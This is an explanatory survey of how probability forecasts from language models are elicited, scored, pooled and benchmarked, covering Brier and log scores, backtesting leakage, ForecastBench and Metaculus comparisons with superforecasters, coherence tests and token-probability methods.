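# Eliciting and aggregating language model probabilities for forecasting questions

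## What is a language-model forecast, and how is it scored?

A language-model forecast is a probability that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, assigns to a future event. The model is usually given a forecasting question, which is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. In most of the research, the answer is yes or no. After the deadline, someone applies the rules to resolve the question, and the probability is scored. Researchers compare these scores with those of ordinary people, of prediction markets (exchanges where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price works as a probability) and of superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to a 2021 set of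 10,392 multiple-choice questions, on which the language models of the day did much worse than people.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a tournament for bots, which are programs that send questions to language models and submit the answers. One question, from early 2026, was whether OpenAI would file an S-1 before 15 March. An S-1 is the registration statement that opens the way to a US stock-market listing. American companies can submit a draft S-1 confidentially before filing publicly, so the question's detailed terms have to specify whether a draft counts. Two forecasters who read that point differently might answer 5% and 25% even if they agree about what OpenAI is likely to do.

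Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, all with the same prompt. Besides the question, the prompt contains its background, the resolution rules, today's date and a long summary of recent news from a search service. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in no and one that ends in yes. Metaculus also reminds it that the world mostly changes slowly. The model then writes its forecast as a percentage on the last line.

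That percentage is a stated probability. A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead read off the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word, or fit a small classifier to its internal activations. A single number from any of these methods is rarely the final forecast. Metaculus, for example, pools five forecasts to produce each submission from its own bots. A developer may then correct the pooled figure by limiting it to between 3% and 97%, or by Platt scaling, which adjusts its log-odds using a slope and an intercept.

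The final number can change at six stages: question, evidence, reasoning, probability, pooling and correction. A headline about how well "a model" forecasts usually describes the combined result of these stages, and identifying which one was responsible takes care. In Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction-market questions, Yang and colleagues give every model the same search results and market prices so that a model can't score higher just by searching better.

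Suppose the OpenAI chain ends at 10%. On 15 March somebody checks the filings against the rules and records the outcome as 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Nobody can tell from one outcome whether 10% was right, so researchers average scores over hundreds of questions.

### Keeping the answer out of the forecast

A model can't recall the outcome of an event that happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Questions about later events are therefore a much cleaner test than most benchmarks. The safest method is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and then wait. This takes months, so researchers often backtest instead. They take questions that have already resolved, choose a model whose cutoff falls before the outcomes, and restrict its search engine to pages from before the simulated forecasting date.

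Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe how testing forecasters on past events can go wrong. One problem is that a search engine's date filter can let through later information. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, restricted the results to the months before the award, and found a page dated January 2024 that highlighted the prize. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars, comments and advertisements show current material next to old articles.

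Search rankings can also leak later information, though more subtly. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, presumably because today's ranking algorithm reflects what happened on that date in 2021. Filtering out pages that contain later information won't catch this, because every page may be genuine and old, and the hint is in their order.

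The choice of questions can also leak answers. In 2021, it was an open question whether Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A 2025 backtest can include that question only if it has already resolved, and because she would have turned 100 in 2026, it can only have resolved as no. Paleka and colleagues estimate that a forecaster could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set, and at least 10% in another, just from knowing that they had resolved early. Questions that researchers generate from news articles after the fact are probably worse, since newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. On one such set, weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes/no answers right by using shortcuts.

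Stated cutoffs are also inexact. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting that November between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting from the model's release date. A model can't have information about events after its release unless someone adds it to the instructions supplied with the model.

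Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reproduce real ignorance. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper that Metaculus cites in a May 2026 synthesis of forecasting research, measured a 52% gap in Brier score (an error measure defined below) when models had to pretend not to know things. Most of these backtesting faults make models look more accurate than they are. Metaculus therefore distrusts claims of superhuman accuracy that rest on backtests, including the AIA Forecaster's claim to match superforecasters, though it thinks that team handled the problem best.

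### Scores

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 10% on the OpenAI question scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the answer is no and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is yes. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

A count of correct calls can miss a forecaster's overconfidence. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an event whose true probability is 60%. One forecaster gives it 60% and another gives it 100%. Both favour yes, so both are right 60% of the time, but the Brier score distinguishes them. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term, here 0.24, comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero for the first forecaster and 0.16 for the second, so their expected scores are 0.24 and 0.40.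 Statisticians call the rule "proper" because forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

The log score is also proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who put 90% on the true outcome scores 0.105, and one who put 10% on it scores 2.303. When a mistaken forecaster goes from 90% sure to 99% sure, the Brier score rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log score doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. If the forecaster is 100% sure and wrong, the log score is infinite. Developers cap their bots' forecasts because a single reading error made with total confidence can wipe out a season's gains.

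The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is 2.20, 10% is −2.20 and 99% is 4.60. The step from 98% to 99% (0.70) is larger than the step from 50% to 60% (0.41) because it halves the chance of being wrong. Log odds also let a forecaster update on evidence by addition. If the base rate is 20%, or −1.39, and the forecaster learns something three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, the log odds rise by ln 3, or 1.10, to −0.29, which is 43%.

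A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance occur. Expected calibration error measures how far her forecasts are from this match. Because few forecasts have exactly the same probability, analysts group them into bins and find the gap between the average forecast and the share of yes outcomes in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 questions a 20% chance of resolving yes and another 40 a 50% chance. If 6 of the first group (10%) and 24 of the second (60%) resolve yes, she is off by ten percentage points in both groups, so her expected calibration error is 0.10.

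Calibration alone is a poor guide to skill. To see why, split the Brier score into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in 1973: Brier score = calibration term − separation + uncertainty. The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps just described. Separation measures how widely the groups' actual frequencies spread around b, the share of all questions that resolve yes. (Murphy called this "resolution", which is unrelated to how a question resolves.) Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Here are four forecasters on the same 100 questions, 30 of which resolve yes.

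| Forecasts | Calibration term | Separation | Uncertainty | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 30% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 20% on 60 questions, 50% on 40 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% on the same 60, 60% on the same 40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |

The forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. The forecaster in the third row hedges by giving probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence warrants. Her calibration is visibly off, yet she easily beats the base-rate forecaster. Hedging worsens her Brier score by only 0.01 compared with the last row.

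Calibration error and Brier score also rank forecasters differently in real results. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues compared forecasts with market prices on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them sports. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a smaller calibration error than the market prices (0.060 against 0.069) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187).

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments

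Most of the live evidence comparing models with skilled people comes from two projects. One is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025), it releases a new round of 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as whether riots in the Philippines over a coming month will exceed their recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the two halves count equally.

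Entrants join at different times and so answer different questions, which makes raw Brier scores unfair, because anyone can score well on easy questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty in two ways. On market questions, it uses the market's own Brier score as the baseline. On data questions, it fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. Since March 2026 it has published the results on a scale from 0 to 100%, where 50% matches coin-flip guessing. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that this change leaves the rankings as they were.

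ForecastBench has two leaderboards. On the Baseline leaderboard, models work without tools or market prices. On the Tournament leaderboard, developers may add search, extra training or pooling, and models see the market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the top model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it repeated the price on 26 of 122 questions. Even when the outcome of a question is still unknown, a model can copy other people's forecasts, and a score it gets that way reveals little about its own judgement.

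Metaculus' *FutureEval* combines a leaderboard of models on a fixed prompt, tournaments in which outside developers enter bots for prize money, and human forecasters for comparison. Metaculus reports that 173 bots competed in spring 2026 on 297 scored questions, some of them numeric or multiple choice. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their record and calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, then combined the forecasts within each group (by the median, for yes/no questions) and compared the two groups on the 99 shared questions.

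The comparison between the bots and the Pros uses a variant of the log score. On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the bots' and the Pros' probabilities for the true outcome. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 means the bots' probability for the true outcome was roughly 18% lower than the Pros', in relative terms.

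Metaculus has people and bots answer the same questions at the same time, but it uses only about a hundred questions a season. ForecastBench has thousands of forecasts, but its superforecasters last took part in July 2024. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so ForecastBench compares them only through other models that share questions with each.

### Where accuracy stands

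Until recently, people forecast better than models on both Metaculus and ForecastBench. In the four quarterly comparisons that Metaculus summarised in its May 2026 synthesis, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. The 95% interval reached zero only in the second. On ForecastBench in October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, and projected that models would catch up around November 2026.

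The gap then closed faster than the Metaculus record suggested. In spring 2026 the bot team scored −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37, and −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions. The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the newest score, −0.26, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The best individual Pros keep a small edge, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

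The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means that a test failed to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and around 0.15 for xAI and Google DeepMind, whose systems could well be slightly worse than superforecasters.

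Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving models with a human baseline that hadn't been updated since 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Near-parity is still believable because the Metaculus comparison, which doesn't have this flaw, produced almost the same result.

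Matching superforecasters on market questions is also a lower standard than it sounds. Dominus (2026) recomputed the ForecastBench scores as of 11 August and found that 442 forecasters had done worse than the market price available to them. None had beaten it after he corrected for the number of forecasters tested. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the competing AI firms, had already described such placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head matches. That seems right, because only 42 of 539 people in the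 autumn 2025 Cup forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Bots probably gain from this, since they can keep answering without tiring.

Most of the systems at the top of these tables are elaborate pipelines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concluded in November 2026 that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions but still trail superforecasters on conditional ones ("if X happens, how likely is Y?"), and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems. The tournament results are consistent with this. Metaculus's own bots, which use a single prompt and a news summary, had reached the top ten in every earlier tournament, and one won in early 2025. In spring 2026, none reached the top ten and only one made the top twenty.

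## How good is the probability a model states?

A model states a probability as text. The prompt ends with an instruction such as "give a number from 0 to 100, followed by a percent sign", and the model writes its reply one token (a word, part of a word or a short run of digits) at a time. When it reaches the number, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps 40% to "15", 25% to "10" and the rest to other numbers. Software picks one at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one. Another program, the parser, then finds the number in the reply and converts it to a probability.

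A stated probability such as "15%" is one draw from a distribution, so a second attempt may produce "10%". How often the answer changes depends on the model and the question. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the same stock-market questions five times, and 95% of its answers were identical every time.

How the probability is extracted from a model's reply matters more than one might expect. Andrews and Sarkar accept only a strictly formatted reply with a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise repeat the query. For forecasts that follow written reasoning, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the number from the reasoning. Some replies yield no number. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) got usable forecasts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,152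 recent questions, compared with about 1,500 for each of the other models they tested. They warn that these failures aren't random, so they compare two models only on questions that both answered. Older, smaller models were much worse at giving usable numbers. When Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, asked models ranging from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 for a probability, most gave too few meaningful numbers or contradicted themselves.

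The probability a model states may not reflect a belief it already held. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked an OpenAI model how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen hiker who lists every bird he sees, both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model wrote 2% when asked for one number, and values from 0.5% to 5%, averaging 1.925%, when asked for five estimates with weights. These two answers nearly agree, but on probability problems with a computable answer, the request for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights instead of ignoring them changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the wording of the request had changed the estimates themselves.

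However, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced models' internal activations and found evidence that the models computed a confidence signal while answering a question, stored it just after the answer and retrieved it when asked how confident they were. This may not apply to forecasting, where the probability is itself the answer, so there may be no earlier answer for such a signal to evaluate. A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect its internal signal. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, even though their internal activations carry information about which answers are correct.

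### Percentages, scales and round numbers

Researchers use both percentages and decimals, which can express the same forecasts. A 1–10 scale is less precise. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses one that runs from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely" and rescales the answer to lie between 0 and 1. Neighbouring answers are about ten percentage points apart, so a model can't express the difference between a 2% chance and a 5% chance.

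Models leave most of a percentage scale unused. The best measurements come from question answering. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for their confidence in answers to knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and multiples of five made up 89% to 97%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

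Changing the scale reduced rounding to multiples of five but did not eliminate it. On a scale from 0 to 73, the share of multiples of five in GPT-5.2's replies fell from 94% to 77%. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58%, and one small model gave a fifth of its answers well outside the permitted range. Making the sampling more random made little difference.

Dai and Wang suspect that models favour round numbers because these are common in training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that tuned models avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number. Multiples of ten, excluding the endpoints, appear about an eighth as often as they would by chance in picks from 1 to 20, and almost never in picks from 1 to 100. The preference for round numbers seems specific to contexts such as confidence and probability, where people also round. *Anthropomimetic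 Uncertainty* (2025) describes how speakers use round numbers to signal that they don't know the exact value, and models may have learned this convention along with the numbers. Some researchers tell the model not to favour round numbers.

Rounding an otherwise correct forecast to the nearest 5% moves it by at most 2.5 points, which adds a negligible amount, at most about 0.0006, to its expected Brier score. Rounding matters more near 0% and 100%, because a forecast of 2% rounded down to zero gets an infinite log score if the event happens. Replying "95" to nearly every question is a different and larger fault, because it gives the same probability to events with quite different chances.

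Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which all seven models they tried separated their right answers from their wrong ones slightly better than on 0–100. This advice may not carry over to forecasting without a test of the probabilities themselves, because a forecaster needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Jhang found that smaller scales increased the error on problems with a computable answer, so the percentage scale is still the safer choice for forecasting.

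### What a model means by "unlikely"

Expressing probabilities in words loses more information than using a numerical scale. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 geopolitical forecasts by people and rounded the probabilities to match common expressions of likelihood, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

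When a model states a probability in words, the reader also has to guess the number. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines ten phrases as probability ranges. Without those definitions, few readers would guess that "unlikely" covers 30% to 40%, above "chances are slight" (20% to 30%).

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, measured what probabilities models assign to such words when the prompt doesn't define them. They gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", asked ten times for the number each one describes, and compared the answers with average human readings from 20 earlier studies. The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other words higher numbers. The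 largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

The gap also looked about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider this only suggestive. People may read a model's "unlikely" as a smaller chance than the number the model itself gives for the word, and so be too reassured by a sentence such as "side effects are unlikely".

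A second experiment measured how accurately models convert numbers into words and back. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then, in a separate query, asked the same model what number that phrase represents. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Meta's Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7, which is worse than the average error of 25 from answering 50 every time.

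For the best models, this loss is tolerable when the same model chooses and interprets the word. An error of 4.5 points adds about 0.002 to the expected Brier score of an otherwise correct forecast, or somewhat more if the errors are uneven. If a reader instead takes "possible" to mean 37% when the model means 51%, the error adds about 0.02. Both experiments tested words in isolation, with one set of prompts, and the human averages predate these models by decades, so the exact gaps may differ in real forecasts. A developer can avoid the problem by asking the model for a number instead of a word.

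### Forecasts from the question alone

Li and colleagues tested how good models' stated probabilities are without outside information. They sampled 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, on subjects from cryptocurrency to weather. They gave six models only the wording of each question, with no search results, news or market prices. The main results come from the roughly half of the questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

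The baseline is a forecast that always gives the base rate, the share of questions that resolved yes. It would score 0.216, which implies that the outcomes split roughly 32% to 68%. The last column below shows the model's improvement as a percentage of that score.

| Model | Brier score | Improvement on base rate | As a share of the base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 | 15% |
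| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 | −8% |

All four Claude models beat the base rate by a small but statistically significant margin. The larger of the two Qwen models, from Alibaba, was indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one was significantly worse. Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

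Li and colleagues also split the Brier score of the Opus forecasts into the three parts described earlier. Subtracting separation (0.034) from uncertainty (0.215) and adding the calibration term (0.012) gives the score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved it only to 0.181. The main weakness was that the forecasts did too little to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't.

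Li and colleagues call the later questions "post-cutoff", but the date they use, 30 June 2025, is before the training cutoffs they list for three of the four Claude models. About 480 of the questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its cutoff of January 2026, so its training data could have included the outcomes. This doesn't seem to have helped much, because Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was in March 2025, had the best score. The comparison with the base rate is slightly unfair to the models, since nobody knows the exact base rate until the questions resolve.

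An earlier test by Lukas Nel, which Li and colleagues cite, was less favourable. Most frontier models did worse than the base rate on 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi. Market prices are a much higher standard than the base rate. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), individual models' Brier scores on 208 questions from the forecasting site Manifold were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's, even when the market price was taken at each model's training cutoff.

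These results come from models given no evidence, unlike the leading systems. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) examined markets on whether particular words would come up in companies' earnings calls, and found that adding relevant text to the prompt substantially improved the forecasts.

### Low scores without skill

The base rate matters because a Brier score can be low just from most questions resolving the same way. If 5% of the questions in a set resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 5% to all of them scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which looks better than the superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench but takes no skill.

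One remedy is the Brier skill score, which *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes as a comparison with a "lazy" forecaster. The last column of the table gives this score with the base rate as the lazy forecast. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the base rate's Brier score, and only a positive value indicates skill.

Averaging scores over mixed questions can also hide large differences in forecasting ability. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. Someone who forecasts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125. Someone who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but can sort the other questions into those with a 72% chance and those with a 28% chance, also scores about 0.125, even though forecasting every rare event perfectly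 would be far more remarkable.

The same caution applies to comparisons between subjects. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport in the Polymarket study. It may have been better at forecasting geopolitics, or a larger share of the geopolitical questions may have resolved the same way. We can't tell which from the scores without a base rate for each subject.

### Coherence and Dutch books

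A forecast's accuracy can't be measured until the outcome is known, but some errors are visible immediately. Suppose a model gives a 14% chance that OpenAI will file its S-1 before 15 March and, in a separate conversation, a 90% chance that it won't. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but these add up to 104%.

A bettor could exploit this if the model traded at its stated probabilities, with each one as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. The bettor would sell the model both contracts for $0.14 + $0.90 = $1.04 and later pay out exactly $1, because exactly one of them will win. The profit is 4 cents whatever OpenAI does. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution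 fits them all.

Andrews and Sarkar use the size of the guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. To keep it finite, they limit the total stake to one unit, counting each $1 contract as a stake of one. The two S-1 contracts make a stake of two, so the profit is 2 cents per unit. In general, if pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against) and Mᵢⱼ is 1 when event i happens under outcome j and 0 otherwise, then

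profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. The profit in that outcome also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the example, moving both forecasts by two points, to 12% and 88%, makes them coherent.

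Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) from August to December 2025, after the release of GPT-OSS-120B. They showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a smaller rise and a rise of at least one standard deviation. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one, and the model forecast each event in a separate session.

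In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to "one or the other", which should have equalled the sum of the first two, 78.33%. Buying a third of a contract on each of the first two and selling a third of a contract on the last guarantees a profit of 1.1% of the stake. Over all 100 stock-days, the mean profit was 0.2%, and it reached 1% on six. Rounding can't explain this, since rounding answers to four decimal places could produce a profit of at most 0.005%.

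GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar compared. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, and a bettor trading against its probabilities could guarantee a profit of 20% of the stake. More coherent models were also generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy.

That correlation is easy to overrate because the Brier scores ran only from 0.197 to 0.216, and most pairs of models did not differ reliably in accuracy. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who ignored the 60-day history and gave each event its bell-curve probability would score about 0.205, near the middle of that range. The ranking may therefore show mainly that incoherent models stray further from sensible base rates. Some of the models also had training cutoffs later than the dates in the sample, which could have improved their accuracy.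 Coherence alone does not make forecasts accurate, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

Coherence tests are more useful for showing how easily a prompt can move a forecast. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the notes significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, some roughly tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and a guess of 70% that the person admitted was uninformed. Asking about two stocks at once also made the forecasts less coherent.

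Asking for all 14 probabilities in a single query removed nearly all the incoherence, so the model can evidently give consistent probabilities when it produces them together. Users who ask one question at a time don't get that benefit. More information can make coherence worse, as it did when Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name and a recent headline. News may still be worth including, because a headline can improve the accuracy of each forecast while making the set less consistent.

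## Do token probabilities forecast better than stated ones?

A researcher with access to a model's token probabilities can use all the numbers the model might have written, instead of only the one it wrote. The researcher can also ask for a yes or no answer and take the probability of "Yes" as the forecast.

There is little evidence that token probabilities forecast better than the number the model writes, though they take almost no effort to collect. Researchers use "token probability" and "logprob" (its logarithm) for at least four different quantities, and not all of them estimate the chance of an event. Of two tests on forecasting questions, one combines token probabilities with other improvements, so their separate effect is unclear, and the other finds almost no difference.

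### Four quantities that share a name

The simplest method compares the two possible answers to a yes/no question. If P(Yes) is the probability that the next token is "Yes", then

forecast = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Suppose a model is asked whether OpenAI will file its S-1 by 15 March, and it assigns a probability of 0.12 to "Yes", 0.72 to "No" and 0.16 to other tokens. The forecast is the "Yes" probability divided by the total for "Yes" and "No", which is 0.12/0.84, or 14%. This measures how likely the model is to reply "Yes" rather than "No".

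Dividing by the sum discards the other tokens, including some that begin real answers, such as "Probably not". Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that no obvious rule assigns a reply like "probably heads" to an outcome. But the division may matter little. In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) used P(Yes) without dividing and found that this changed their forecasts by less than 1% on average.

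Another method asks for a percentage and averages all the numbers the model might have written. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, weight each candidate number pᵢ by its token probability wᵢ:

forecast = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

spread = √(Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − forecast)² / Σ wᵢ)

Suppose the candidates are 60, 70 and 80, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forecast is 30 + 21 + 16 = 67%. The squared distances from 67 are 49, 9 and 169. Their weighted average is 61, so the spread is √61, or about 8 points. A model that always writes its most likely number would answer 60%.

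The weighted average is what we'd get by drawing a number from the model many times and averaging the draws. A single random draw has a worse expected Brier score, by the variance of the draws, which is 0.006 here. But the average can be a worse forecast than the model's most likely number. If the event really has a 60% chance, moving from the most likely number, 60%, to the average, 67%, makes the forecast worse.

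The spread shows how undecided the model is about which number to write, not how uncertain the event is. A model that is sure a coin is fair should put all its weight on "50", so the spread would be zero even though nobody can predict the flip.

A third quantity covers every token in the answer. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the mean token probability is

score = (1/T) Σ P(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens).

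This measures how probable the model's wording was. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "No" and almost 1 to each of the four tokens that complete a stock sentence. The arithmetic mean is 0.92, even though the model gave only 0.6 to the word that matters. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) instead uses the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product of the T token probabilities. That gives 0.90 here, and it falls faster when one token is very improbable. With either mean, a confident "Yes" and a confident "No" both score highly, so using the score as a forecast requires subtracting it from 1 after a "No".

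Finally, a model can judge an answer it has already given. Software shows it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true, and computes

P(True) = P("True" | question, answer) / (P("True" | question, answer) + P("False" | question, answer)).

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) for question answering in 2022. It measures the model's confidence that a given answer is correct. If the answer is "No" and P(True) is 0.85, the implied probability of "Yes" is 15%. The method makes less sense when the answer is a probability, because no outcome makes "15%" true or false.

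All four methods need access to token probabilities. Some closed models provide them: Soru and Marshall read them from GPT-4o, and Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, read them from GPT-4.1. Wagner and Abend's description of them as unavailable for closed models is therefore too broad. Access depends on the provider and the model, so a developer should check before building a system that needs it. If an interface hides the probabilities, the developer can ask for a yes or no many times and count the replies, but this is expensive. When P(Yes) is 10%, an estimate from a hundred replies has a standard error of three percentage points.

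### Why the next word is not a forecast

Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show why a token's probability can differ from the event's. A model that has learned only to continue text should give "heads" a probability equal to the word's share in similar passages, which depends on what people choose to write as well as on how coins land. A model that has learned to predict the toss should put all its probability on "heads", because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time. A user who wants the 60% figure therefore needs the model to write it in its answer.

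Language models first learn to match the distribution of text, which is a skewed record of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Developers then train the model to give good replies. Reward-based training scores individual replies, so it pushes probability towards the best one, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

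P(Yes) would normally match the chance of a future event only if the model's belief about that chance were correct and the model chose its answer at random in proportion to that belief. Choosing this way would be strange for a system whose developers reward accuracy. Stating a probability involves no such conflict, since the most accurate report is the belief itself. Researchers often find that token probabilities exceed the share of answers that are right, which they call overconfidence. Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to expect the two to agree.

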